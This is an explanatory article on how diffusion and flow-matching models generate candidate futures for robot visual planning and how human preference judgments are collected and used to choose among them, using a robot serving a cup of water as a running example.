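# Diffusion Models in Robot Visual Planning: Choosing Among Generated Futures by Preference

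## Background: how a model generates a robot's future and what it means to prefer one

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise step by step, so that it can turn random noise into an image, a video or a sequence of actions. In robot visual planning, the model generates images or video of what could happen next in front of the robot's camera. Each prediction is a candidate future, and the robot acts to bring one of them about. The model can generate many candidate futures for the same scene, and human preferences guide the choice among them. Preference alignment means using people's judgments of outcomes to make a system produce or select the outcomes they prefer.

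Suppose a robot must serve a guest a cup of water, and its model generates three candidate futures. The gripper grasps the cup by the handle in the first, grasps it by the lip with its fingers inside in the second, and knocks it over in the third. The example comes from *From Foresight to Forethought* by Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), who trained a robot arm on 100 human demonstrations of picking up a cup and saw all three kinds of behaviour when the arm ran on its own.

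A future is feasible if the robot's body and the physics of the scene permit it. Knocking the cup over is feasible, though it fails at the task. A generated video in which the cup rises into the gripper before the fingers touch it is infeasible, even if it ends with the robot holding the cup. Such faults are common enough that *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats objects that vanish or change shape without cause as a central obstacle. A future succeeds at the task if the instruction has been met by the end. Both the handle grasp and the fingers-in-the-water grasp succeed, in the sense that the robot ends up holding the cup. Preference ranks the futures that are both feasible and successful, and the handle grasp ranks higher because few guests want to drink water that a gripper has been in.

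Physics and the robot's design determine what is feasible, and a camera can often show whether the cup left the table. But which grasp is better depends on people and the occasion. Wu and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the robot completed the task and respected the user's preference. They changed one sentence of the instruction to say that oil covered the handle, which made the handle grasp unsafe and the rim grasp the better choice. Their policy (the program that produces the robot's actions) took only camera images and the arm's position as input, so the new sentence could not alter its behaviour. Its success rate still rose from 30% to 50%. With 20 trials per condition, that difference could be chance, but the standard for success had also changed.

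### From noise to a picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the method the form that much later work builds on. Training starts from a real example, $x_0$. For an image this is a long list of pixel values, for a video a stack of such lists, and for robot motion a list of positions over time. The training program mixes the example with random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

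$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The step number $t$ measures how far the corruption has gone, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on a fixed schedule. Ho and colleagues used a schedule of 1,000 steps. The picture and the noise have about equal weight at step 250 (0.72 against 0.69), and by step 1,000 the picture's weight has dropped to about 0.006, leaving almost only noise.

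A neural network $\varepsilon_\theta$ then receives the corrupted example and the step number, and its task is to output the noise. The loss is the squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\varepsilon}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

No human has to label anything, because the program added the noise itself and so already has the right answer. A network can separate signal from noise well only if its parameters have come to encode what clean examples look like.

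To generate something new, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it subtracts a fraction of the estimated noise and adds back a little fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the factor for step $t$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to step $t$, and $\sigma_t$ sets the size of the fresh noise, which the sampler leaves out on the last step.

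The sampler removes noise in small steps because removing it all at once would produce a blur. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a perfect network can only output the average of all the clean examples that might lie behind a noisy one, and when the noise is heavy, many examples fit. The early steps fix the overall structure, which narrows the range of examples that still fit, and the later steps fill in detail. In a video of the cup, the arm's line of approach would probably settle early and the exact contact of the fingers late, even though the grasp depends on that contact.

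Small steps also make sampling slow, because each needs a run of the network and can't begin until the previous one has finished. A thousand steps would take too long for a robot. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained with 100 noise levels but used a faster sampling method that needed only 10 steps, which took a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card. Their model generated short lists of arm positions. Video is far larger, so most current video models compress the frames first and run the diffusion process on the compressed version. The compressor in Wan 2.1, an open video model that several robotics groups build on, shrinks a video fourfold in time and eightfold in both height and width, according to NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*. One position in the compressed video therefore stands for about 256 in the original.

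### Tying the future to this scene and this instruction

The video a robot generates must begin with the scene in front of its camera and show the task in the instruction, so the network takes both as extra inputs, which is called conditioning. In *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) first took a video model trained without a starting image and forced the first frame to match the camera image during sampling, but the later frames drifted away from the real scene. They got better results by supplying the first frame throughout training and placing a copy of it beside every noisy frame at every denoising step, which kept the table and the objects on it in place. A pretrained language model converted the instruction into a list of numbers for the network.

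Conditioning can be weak, in the sense that the output looks plausible but has little to do with the instruction. Du and colleagues strengthened it with classifier-free guidance. The network makes two noise estimates at each step, one with the image and instruction ($c$) and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\varepsilon = (1+\omega)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \omega\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

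With $\omega = 0$, this is the ordinary conditional estimate. Larger values make the videos follow the instruction more closely but generally make them less varied. Variety is important when a system chooses among its outputs.

Many recent systems use flow matching, a close relative. Instead of estimating noise, the network estimates a velocity, the direction in which to move a noisy sample so that it becomes a clean one. With $x$ for a real example and $s$ running from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise), the training loss is

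$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\varepsilon,\,s}\,\big\|v_\theta\big((1-s)\,\varepsilon + s\,x,\; s,\; c\big) - (x - \varepsilon)\big\|^2$$

The target $x-\varepsilon$ is the straight line from the noise to the example; *Solving Inverse Problems with Flow-based Models via Model Predictive Control* (2026) presents the same target without conditioning. To generate, the sampler starts at noise and follows the learned velocity in small steps. Its paths are not quite straight, because many training lines pass through the same region and the network learns their average. They are still straighter than those of an ordinary diffusion model, which is why fewer steps suffice, according to *StocBench* (2026). Lai and colleagues show that the two methods are essentially equivalent when the starting noise is Gaussian, and what follows applies to both.

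### Why different noise gives different futures

A single number can represent the choice of grasp in the cup problem, with −1 for gripping the handle and +1 for putting the fingers inside. If 30% of the demonstrations grip the handle and 70% put the fingers inside, a network trained by ordinary regression to output the demonstrated number will learn to output the average, 0.4. That value matches neither grasp, and on a real cup the hand might hit the rim. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) describes this averaging as a familiar weakness of behaviour cloning, the direct imitation of demonstrated actions, and notes that the resulting motions can be unsafe.

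Given the same data, a diffusion model instead draws a starting number from a bell curve and moves it to −1 or +1. If the sampler adds no fresh noise along the way, the starting number alone determines which. Paths along a line then cannot cross, so the lowest 30% of starting values (those below about −0.52) must all end at the handle, and the rest must end inside the cup. A real video has far more than one dimension, and the boundaries between regions are less simple, but the starting noise still determines the result if no fresh noise is added. Chi and colleagues describe the starting noise as helping to select among "convergence basins", regions from which the denoising steps lead to the same kind of result. Fresh noise during sampling adds a second source of variation and can move a sample from one basin to another. Without it, the same starting noise reproduces the same future, so an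 engineer can replay a bad one.

Chi and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a robot arm that had to push a T-shaped block and could go around it on the left or the right. Their model learned both routes and kept to one of them within each run. Two older methods favoured one side, and another did not keep to either route.

A system can therefore draw several starting noises, generate a future from each and execute the one that scores highest, which engineers call best-of-N selection. If three draws in ten grip the handle, six independent draws will include at least one handle grasp about 88% of the time. How often each behaviour appears depends on what the demonstrators happened to do, which may differ from what a guest would want. Wu and colleagues attribute many run-time errors to a policy that can already produce the right behaviour but assigns too much probability to another. But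 if no demonstration comes close to the right behaviour, extra draws are unlikely to produce it.

### Policies, video planners and world models

Three kinds of model appear in these systems, and their names are not always consistent across papers. The surest way to tell them apart is by their inputs and outputs.

| Model | Goes in | Comes out | In the cup example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | Recent observations | A sequence of actions | Motor commands that take the gripper to the handle, with no picture of the result |
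| Video planner | Current image and instruction | A video of the task being done | A film of the gripper lifting the cup, with no motor commands |
| World model | Current observation and an action | The next observation | What the camera will show if the robot carries out those commands, a spill included |

A diffusion policy generates actions without predicting future observations. Chi and colleagues left those observations out because doing so made generation faster and the actions more accurate. Their policy outputs a sequence of actions, the robot executes the first part of it, and the policy then runs again on new images. The part executed before the next run is called an action chunk.

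A video planner's output, by contrast, is easy for a person to inspect but cannot drive a motor directly. Another component has to work out the commands. This is often an inverse dynamics model, which infers the commands that would produce the motion between frames. The planner itself never receives an action as input.

A world model takes the robot's actions as input, so it can predict what would happen if the robot took a particular action. The prediction need not be an image. Wu and colleagues used a diffusion policy to propose grasps and a world model, which was not a diffusion model, to predict the consequences of each over 64 time steps. The world model made its predictions in a compressed numerical state that a person could not read without decoding. NVIDIA's glossary defines the term more loosely and lets the "action" be a sentence of language, which would make most video planners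 world models too. The narrower definition is more useful for planning, because only a model that takes the robot's actual commands can test them. World action models don't fit neatly into either category, because they are policies built on a video model and predict future observations and actions together.

What the starting noise represents also depends on the kind of model. Two draws from a policy are two things the robot might do, whereas two draws from a world model, given the same action, are two ways the world might respond, and the robot can't choose between them. If one draw shows the cup safely lifted and the other shows it slipping, picking the first doesn't help, because the commands behind both are identical. Wu and colleagues therefore define the planning problem as choosing the action plan whose outcomes are best on average, though in their experiments they used only the single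 most likely outcome for each plan. A video planner generates the robot's motion and the world's response together, so a draw may look good because the plan is good or because the world happened to respond favorably.

### History

In 2022, Janner, Du and colleagues introduced the approach with Diffuser, in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. Diffuser denoised an entire plan at once, with states and actions together in one array, and a separate guide function could push each denoising step toward plans with higher reward. It was meant to address a known problem in planning with learned models, where a powerful optimizer exploits the model's errors and produces plans that look more like adversarial examples than good trajectories. Diffuser tried to avoid this by making planning and sampling nearly the same operation. In February 2023, Du and colleagues extended the idea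 to video with UniPi, whose conditioning is described above. On simulated block-arranging tasks with unfamiliar combinations of instructions, UniPi completed 60% of the placements, against 13% for the best alternative tested. Diffusion Policy followed a month later. It generated only actions and improved on earlier methods by an average of 46.9% across 15 tasks. Video-based policies took some years to catch on. The NVIDIA post, whose author still called world action models a small subfield in October 2025, describes them as a mainstream line of robot research in 2026.

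### Turning preferences into numbers

A system that chooses among futures needs a scorer, meaning anything that assigns a number or a verdict to a candidate future. People, for their part, often supply comparisons: this grasp is better than that one. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score $r$ and makes the probability that a person prefers A to B depend on the difference:

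$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two grasps have equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose each one 50% of the time. If the handle grasp scores one point more than the fingers-inside grasp, the model predicts that people will choose the handle grasp about 73% of the time. To fit the scores, researchers collect many comparisons and adjust $r$ until the predicted percentages match the observed choices as closely as possible. The same curve is used in the losses for retraining a generator on preferences.

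Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every future changes nothing. The scores can therefore rank a set of futures without showing whether any of them is acceptable. If the robot's model generates only a spill and a hand in the water, one of the two will still rank higher. A 73% preference for the handle could mean that everyone mildly prefers it or that roughly a quarter of people firmly want something else. The preference model also gives each option a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

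The score depends on both the future and the instruction. Once there is oil on the handle, the other grasp should score higher, but a scorer that never receives the instruction cannot make that change. The score also combines everything the judges responded to into a single number. If they look mainly at where the cup ends up, they may always prefer a video in which it floats into the gripper, and the fitted score will then rank a future the robot cannot produce above all those it can.

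## Three ways to plan with generated futures

A builder who wants the robot to pick up the cup by its handle can combine these models in three ways. A video planner can generate a video of the whole task, and another component then works out the motor commands. A world action model can generate the future and the commands together. Or a policy can propose several sets of commands while a world model predicts what each would lead to. The designs differ in what a preference is applied to, the data they need, their speed, and how often the robot takes a new camera image into account.

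| Design | What a preference can act on | Training data | Time per decision | New camera image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video planner, then action extraction | The video, before any commands exist | Mostly video; recorded robot commands for the extraction step, or none | Seconds to minutes | Usually only before each video |
| World action model | A future together with its commands, if the system keeps the future | Video, and robot data with recorded commands | A fraction of a second in fast systems | Before each action chunk |
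| Policy with a world model | The predicted result of each proposed action chunk | Demonstrations for the policy; commands and their results for the world model | Grows with the number and length of the predictions | Before each action chunk |

### A video first, then the commands

1X (2026), which makes the home humanoid NEO, described a system of the first kind in January. Its video model has 14 billion parameters and was first trained on web video, then on 900 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands. The model could then generate video of manipulation in general but was poor at showing NEO doing it, so 1X added 70 hours of robot video. Picking and placing made up 98.5% of the robot data. For most other tasks, such as ironing a shirt, the model had to rely on what it had learned from videos of people.

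1X gets the motor commands from an inverse dynamics model, which takes two frames of the video and infers the actions between them:

$$\hat a_{t:t+8} = g(o_t,\; o_{t+8})$$

Here $o_t$ and $o_{t+8}$ are two images eight frames apart in the video, and $g$ is the network. In 1X's version, both images pass through a network pretrained to estimate depth, and a flow-matching component turns the result into commands. The system slides this window along the video, repeats the estimate with several starting noises and averages the results to get a smooth motion. Averaging does less harm here than when a policy must choose between two grasps, because the images already show which grasp the hand is making and usually only one motion connects them.

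1X trained the inverse dynamics model on 400 hours of unfiltered robot data, including random movements that accomplished nothing. These movements are still useful because the network only has to learn how NEO's body looks when its motors move in a given way, so nobody has to demonstrate a task well. 1X also uses the network to reject generated videos whose motion NEO's body could not follow, and to choose among versions of the video model. To compare versions, 1X measures how much the commands extracted from a generated video differ from those in a real recording, allowing for some difference in timing. A video model that makes attractive pictures but misplaces the hand would score badly on this test.

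Generating 5 seconds of video takes 11 seconds on several graphics processors, and extracting the commands takes 1 second more. A robot that waits for each plan would move for only 5 seconds out of every 17. While it moves, it runs open loop, which means it doesn't use new camera images to correct its commands. If the cup slips after one second, the arm continues the serving motion without it. The robot could instead replan by generating a new plan from the current camera view. 1X expects to need replanning for tasks longer than 5 seconds.

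The slow pace at least gives a person or a vision-language model time to watch the whole 5-second video before NEO moves, and to reject one in which the fingers go into the water. 1X also tried generating eight videos and executing the best one, which helped on the one task it tested. But the robot may not reproduce the chosen video. The real hand sometimes stopped short of, or went past, an object that the generated hand had grasped.

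### How much of the video the robot copies

An inverse dynamics model needs to be trained on video of the robot itself and recorded commands. *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements by generating video of a human hand and transferring the hand's motion to the robot. The researchers further trained the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 on 1.4 million short clips of people and robots handling objects, which took about 14 days on 128 data-centre graphics processors. They resampled the clips so that a robot takes about as long over a task as a person would, which they found important for transferring skills between different kinds of body.

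The planner outputs a 3-second video. A series of existing programs then takes the place of the inverse dynamics model. One program estimates the pose of the hand in each frame, and another reconstructs the depth of the scene, which keeps the estimated hand from drifting. A third finds the finger angles that bring a robot hand closest to the human one. The last computes how the arm's joints must turn to move the wrist along its path.

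To test the videos alone, Chen and colleagues asked people to photograph their surroundings and propose tasks, and kept 100. Outside annotators judged that 59.3% of the generated videos showed the task completed with plausible motion. With four videos per task, at least one was good enough in 82% of cases. If every video had the same independent chance of success, at least one would be good enough in about 97% of cases. The failures therefore cluster in particular scenes, where generating more candidates helps less than the average would suggest.

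On a humanoid with dexterous hands, 34 of 60 trials succeeded. The robot swept a tennis ball into a bucket in all five attempts but opened a box in only two of ten. On an arm with a two-finger gripper, 14 of 40 trials on the standard tasks succeeded, against 5 of 40 for π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a model pretrained on images and text that then learns to output actions. π0 ran as released, with no training on the test setup, so the comparison shows how the two systems handle an unfamiliar setting and gives little evidence of how well either could do after training on it. Each video took several minutes to generate on a single graphics processor, and the robots executed the plans open loop. Errors in the estimated hand pose caused some of the failures.

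Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dream2Flow*, took still less from the video: the motion of the object. Their robot stays out of the first image and out of the prompt, because general video models that have not learned from robot data tend to produce implausible contact when they try to show one. The video model, which was Google's Veo 3 in the real-world trials, generates a person doing the task. Other programs find the object, track points on it through the video and estimate their depth, using the robot's own depth camera to fix the scale. The result is a path through space for each of $n$ points on the object. The planner then looks for actions $u_t$ that would move the real object along the same paths:

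$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| \hat x_t[i] - \tilde P_t[i] \big\|^2 + C(\hat x_t, u_t) \right)$$

The target position of point $i$ is $\tilde P_t[i]$, and $\hat x_t[i]$ is the position that a model of the object's motion predicts under the planned actions. The term $C$ penalises jerky motions and positions out of the arm's reach. In the real-world trials, a simple motion model treated the grasped part as rigid and attached to the gripper. No one had to demonstrate a task or train the video model. Of 60 real trials, 20 failed. Dharmarajan and colleagues traced 12 failures to the generated video, 4 to the tracking and 4 to the robot's execution.

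These extraction methods matter for preference alignment because a preference can influence only what the robot copies. 1X's videos show NEO's own hands, so choosing a video also chooses how they approach the cup. Large Video Planner copies the wrist's path and the fingers' shape, but the arm's joint calculation sets the elbow's position. Dream2Flow copies the cup's path. It also keeps the choice of handle or rim, but only because it picks the possible grasp nearest to the thumb in the video. A guest who doesn't want a robot arm passing in front of their face couldn't express that by choosing among Dream2Flow's videos, since no robot arm appears in them. The builder would have to write that preference into $C$.

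A robot can sometimes use a new camera image to replan without generating a new video. In a simulated version of the T-block task, Dream2Flow matched the block's current position to the closest point on the generated path and planned the next push from there. This let the robot correct a bad push, but because it kept following the original future, it could not respond to an event that made that future undesirable.

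### One model for the future and the actions

*Video Prediction Policy 2* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a world action model that shortens the whole process to about a fifth of a second. The model also starts from the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 and adds a 0.9-billion-parameter network, the action expert, that generates commands.

The video model was trained on complete subtasks before any actions were added. Each example consists of 49 frames evenly spaced from the start of a subtask to its end, with a caption that states which hand moves, which object it handles and how. The captions are detailed to reduce the number of futures that fit them. A version trained on fixed-length clips, which may stop halfway through the captioned task, followed the instruction in 42% of 50 robot test cases, compared with 90% for the full method. An automated GPT-based evaluator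 judged these results. On the same cases, NVIDIA's 64-billion-parameter video model scored 78%.

Commands need a constant time scale, so Guo and colleagues next trained the model to predict exactly 8 seconds ahead for robots. They then reduced the sampling to a single step. To avoid the blur that one-step sampling normally gives, they used consistency distillation, which trains a fast network to reach the end point that the slow sampler would have reached from the same noise:

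$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(s,s')\,\big\|F_\theta(x_s, s, c) - F_{\bar\theta}(\hat x_{s'}, s', c)\big\|^2\right]$$

The noisy video $x_s$ and the cleaner version $\hat x_{s'}$ lie on the same path of the slow sampler, and the fast network $F_\theta$ is trained to give the same finished video from both. Here $\bar\theta$ is a slowly updated copy of $\theta$, and $\lambda$ is a weight. In half of the training examples, $\hat x_{s'}$ is already the finished video, which keeps the network's outputs in the other examples close to the slow sampler's results. Each starting noise now has one video as its target, so the network is less likely to average several possible videos.

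In the last stage, the action expert learns to generate commands from the video model's internal features. It replaces an inverse dynamics model and doesn't need finished frames. Most of the video model's parameters stay fixed early in this stage, because training on actions can damage what the model has learned from video. When the robot runs, the video step takes about 0.12 seconds and generating the commands takes about 0.1 seconds more, which produces an action chunk lasting 2 seconds. That is 0.11 seconds of computing per second of motion, compared with 2.4 seconds in 1X's system, so the robot has time to start each chunk from a new camera image.

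Guo and colleagues tested Video Prediction Policy 2 on a real two-armed ALOHA robot, using ten categories of task it had not been specifically trained for. It succeeded in 58.5% of trials. π0.5, the successor to π0, reached 40.0%, and another world action model called Fast-WAM reached 20.5%, after both had trained on the same ALOHA data. In simulation, most of the models they compared scored above 94% on the standard LIBERO tasks. When the test moved the objects or changed the instruction, Video Prediction Policy 2's score fell from 98.8% to 45.0%, and the best competitor with a reported result fell to 11.0%.

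On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, Video Prediction Policy 2 had the highest overall success rate, 32.3%, ahead of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra at 22.5%. But on tasks with unfamiliar specifications, Video Prediction Policy 2 succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 31.0% for GPT-6 Astra. A vision-language model that breaks a task into smaller instructions can partly make up for this weakness. On five selected groups of tasks, adding one raised the average from 27.6% to 57.6%.

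Because the captions are detailed, a builder can state a preference directly in the instruction, for example by asking for the handle. The builder can also draw several starting noises and compare the resulting futures, each of which comes with its own commands. But detailed captions may also make these futures more alike, leaving less to choose from. The prediction covers 8 seconds and the commands only 2, so a judge who likes how the cup reaches the guest at second 7 is approving motions that the robot has not yet planned.

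Selecting a future this way works only if the robot's commands match the generated video. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents a joint model called DreamZero and reports that its actions closely follow its generated video even on unfamiliar tasks. The commands and video must also keep matching as the robot moves. The model in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) generates frames and actions in sequence and takes in real camera frames as they arrive. Without those real frames, each new prediction would build on earlier predictions, and small errors could accumulate.

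World action models are also becoming easier to obtain. Runway, a company known for video generation, announced Praxis-1 in September 2026 and released its weights in November under a licence that allows commercial use. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the model has 27 billion parameters and predicts video and actions together. Partners have run it on a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. It succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 episodes on the RoboLab-120 benchmark, against 42.9% for the next-best model Runway lists, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

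Such models need robot data with recorded commands, but ordinary video can replace part of the robot footage. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compares pretraining on web video with pretraining on video of robots under human remote control. After fine-tuning, the robot placed objects with an average error of 16.1 centimetres when pretrained on web video and 16.0 when pretrained on robot video. Either error would be too large for putting a cup on a saucer. The two results are nearly the same, though, and web video is far cheaper to collect. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that the training data for its Cosmos 3 models included 348 million videos and 8 million action samples. The smallest Cosmos 3 policy runs on a computer inside the robot and produces 32 actions per call, which is about 2 seconds of motion at 15 actions a second. NVIDIA also describes a larger policy that runs on a nearby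 workstation, which receives camera images from the robot and sends back action chunks.

### When no picture is left to judge

A system that predicts the future may not show its prediction to anyone. Runway says that Praxis-1, in use, takes camera images, the robot's state and a task, and returns actions. Video Prediction Policy 2 can act on its internal features without turning them into pictures, though a builder could decode them for a judge if the extra time were acceptable. The decoded pictures may still be poor. For RoboDojo, Guo and colleagues used a version that lacks the distillation step and predicts from pure noise in a single pass. Such a prediction would tend to blend several possible futures, so a judge might see a blurred hand near a cup and be unable to tell which grasp the robot will use.

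Other models leave even less to decode. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) predicts the future as a set of features from a video encoder trained without generating pixels. The features may contain the information the policy needs about the cup, but a person cannot view them. *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model to predict compressed future frames as an extra task, which improves the features it uses to choose actions. The robot then runs without making these predictions.

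Planning without generating images saves time, and a builder who cares only about task success may lose nothing by it. It makes preference alignment considerably harder, though, because a person can say which of two videos looks better but would have trouble choosing between two lists of joint angles. The builder then has to state the preference in the instruction, train the planner on it, or add a separate model that shows what the actions would do.

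### Proposed actions and a world model

In this design the policy generates $N$ candidate action chunks from the current image $o$ and the instruction $c$, and the world model predicts what the camera would show after each:

$$a^{(i)} \sim \pi(a \mid o, c), \qquad \hat o^{(i)} \sim p(o' \mid o, a^{(i)}), \qquad i = 1,\dots,N$$

A scorer compares the predicted results of the proposed command chunks, the robot executes the chosen chunk, and the cycle repeats from a new image. Generative predictive control works this way, and Cosmos Policy, a world action model, can plan similarly. Because the commands come before the predicted video, they don't have to be extracted from it. The scorer applies a preference to the predicted consequences of particular commands, but it can choose only among commands that the policy proposes.

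The policy still learns from demonstrations. The world model needs examples of actions and their results, which should include failures, because a model trained without examples of spills has little basis for predicting one. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, removed failed robot attempts from the data for their video planner. Human video can also help, even though it has no motor commands attached. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, NVIDIA pretrained its DreamDojo world model on 44,000 hours of first-person human video, using "latent actions" (compact codes for what changed between frames) in place of real commands. A second round of training on a specific robot then connected the model to that robot's motor commands.

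The world model has to run once for every candidate, so speed is a greater problem than in the joint design. The real-time version of DreamDojo produces 10 frames a second, fast enough for a person to steer a simulated robot live. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) reached 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card and kept the prediction stable for more than 10 minutes. But planning needs prediction that runs faster than real time. In real time, looking 2 seconds ahead takes 2 seconds, and comparing eight candidates one after another takes 16. A builder can run the candidates in parallel, shorten the look-ahead, or predict in a compressed state, as Wu and colleagues did.

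### Choosing an order

In terms of probability, the designs divide up the same quantity, the joint distribution of the next observations $o'$ and the actions $a$:

$$p(o', a \mid o, c) = p(o' \mid o, c)\; p(a \mid o, o', c) = p(a \mid o, c)\; p(o' \mid o, a, c)$$

A world action model learns the left side directly. The middle expression is a video planner followed by an inverse dynamics model, and the right one is a policy followed by a world model. With perfect models, the order would make no difference. In practice, builders usually drop the instruction $c$ from the second factor in each product because they assume it should not affect which motion connects two images or how a cup responds to a push.

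A video planner receives the instruction when it generates the outcome, and it has learned mostly from videos in which people did what the caption says. If the instruction is to serve water, the planner will tend to show water being served, whether or not this robot could do it. A world model receives only the image and the commands, so no instruction biases it toward showing success. Its pictures are therefore better evidence about a particular plan, provided that its training data included plans that fail.

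Some systems support more than one of these designs. *OpenWAM* (2026), a framework from Stanford, lets a builder generate video and actions jointly, one after the other in either order, or separately, all on one shared video model. *τ0-WM* combines two of the designs. One part generates futures and action chunks together, and another predicts the results of candidate chunks from several camera views. Its builders can therefore use the fast joint model to propose action chunks and save the slower predictions for comparing them.

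## Collecting judgments of which outcomes are better

A robot that compares several futures for the cup needs a scorer trained on people's judgments. Before collecting any, a builder must decide who will judge, what they will look at and what question they will answer. Each decision limits which futures the scorer can tell apart.

### What people look at

Recordings of the real robot are the safest material for people to judge because they show what the robot actually does, including its mistakes. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations of each task, ran it from varied starting positions and asked the user to rank the resulting videos. The method is slow, though. Collecting 200 rankings for a single task took about a day.

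Generated videos take no robot time to produce, and they can show a spill without a real one. They also resemble what the scorer will have to judge if the system will choose among generated futures. Real recordings contain no generation errors, such as a cup melting into a gripper, so it is hard to predict how a scorer trained only on them would score a video that shows this. However, people may approve a generated motion that the robot cannot carry out.

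A short description, such as "the gripper lifts the cup by the handle and sets it down upright", is even quicker to judge. But the reader cannot object to something the writer leaves out, such as a finger touching the water. Descriptions work best for preferences about results, such as which cup to bring, and less well for preferences about how the arm moves.

The clips also need to show a range of outcomes. If every clip shows a handle grasp, we can't learn what people think of fingers in the water, however many answers we collect. For their simulated experiments, Tian and colleagues assembled a pool of videos whose outcomes ranged fairly evenly from bad to good.

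### What question they answer

| Question | In the cup example | What the answers give | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two is better? | Handle grasp or fingers inside? | Relative scores | Whether either is acceptable |
| What is the order of three or more? | Handle, fingers inside, spill | Several comparisons at once | Whether any is acceptable |
| Accept or reject? | May the robot serve this cup? | A fixed limit | Which acceptable future is better |
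| Which shows more of an attribute? | Which hand moves faster? | A separate scale for each attribute | How much of it a user wants |
| How many points on a rubric? | 0 to 2 for completing the task | A score for each item | Anything the rubric does not list |

Comparisons are popular because people often find it easier to pick the better of two clips than to score each one out of ten. Two raters with different ideas of what a seven means can still agree on which clip is better. Many forms also let raters answer "equal", which counts as half a vote for each clip in training.

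A very simple scorer is enough to show how a comparison becomes a score. It uses two features of a clip: whether fingers enter the water ($x_1$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no) and how long the grasp takes ($x_2$, in tens of seconds). The score is $r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at zero. Clip A shows a handle grasp that takes 6 seconds, so its features are (0, 0.6). Clip B shows a grasp with the fingers inside that takes 4 seconds, so its features are (1, 0.4). Both clips score zero, and the Bradley–Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The rater picks A. Training then changes the weights to make that answer more probable:

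$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1-P)\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's answer, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 1$, the new weights are 0.5 × (−1, 0.2), or (−0.5, 0.1). Clip A now scores 0.06 and clip B −0.46, so the model predicts that people will choose A 63% of the time.

The weight on time has become positive, so the scorer now rates slow grasps slightly higher, although the rater may have cared only about the water. If the rater next compares two handle grasps and prefers the one that takes 4 seconds to the one that takes 6, the same formula brings the weight on time back very close to zero. The scores of A and B will differ by about $\ln(80/20) = 1.39$ if 80 of 100 answers favour A, no other comparisons affect the weights, and training continues until the weights settle.

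In practice, the scorer is usually a neural network that takes pixels as input, and any two clips differ in many incidental ways, such as lighting or arm position. Pairs of clips that differ in only one respect help separate what the rater cared about from what happened to be in the picture.

Comparisons rank clips but don't establish whether any of them is acceptable. If raters also mark each clip as acceptable or not, the builder can look for the score below which people generally reject clips, and the robot can decline to act when every candidate scores below it.

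### Letting each user set the attributes

Asking about specific attributes avoids having to define "better" for everyone. In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) did this for three simulated robots that walk or hop. They had 100 crowd workers watch pairs of 3-second clips and choose left, right or equal for each attribute. For a two-legged robot called Walker, the attributes were speed, stride length, torso height, preference for one leg and "humanness" (how closely the movement resembled a person's). The workers produced 4,000 labels for each robot.

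Dong and colleagues used these answers to train a network $\zeta$ that turns a motion $\tau$ into a list of attribute strengths between 0 and 1, with a separate Bradley–Terry comparison for each attribute. The network takes in a stretch of motion because a stride can't be seen in a single moment. They then used the network to label a much larger set of motions, and trained a diffusion model to generate motions with given strengths. The diffusion model generates sequences of robot states, such as joint positions, not video.

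At run time the user chooses target strengths $v$ and a mask $m$, a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes matter. The diffusion model generates several candidates, and the system picks the closest match:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\; \big\| \,(v - \zeta(\tau)) \circ m\, \big\|^2$$

The symbol $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the lists, so an attribute with a zero in the mask has no effect. The robot executes the first step of the chosen motion and plans again. A user can slow the walk by changing one number, without retraining anything.

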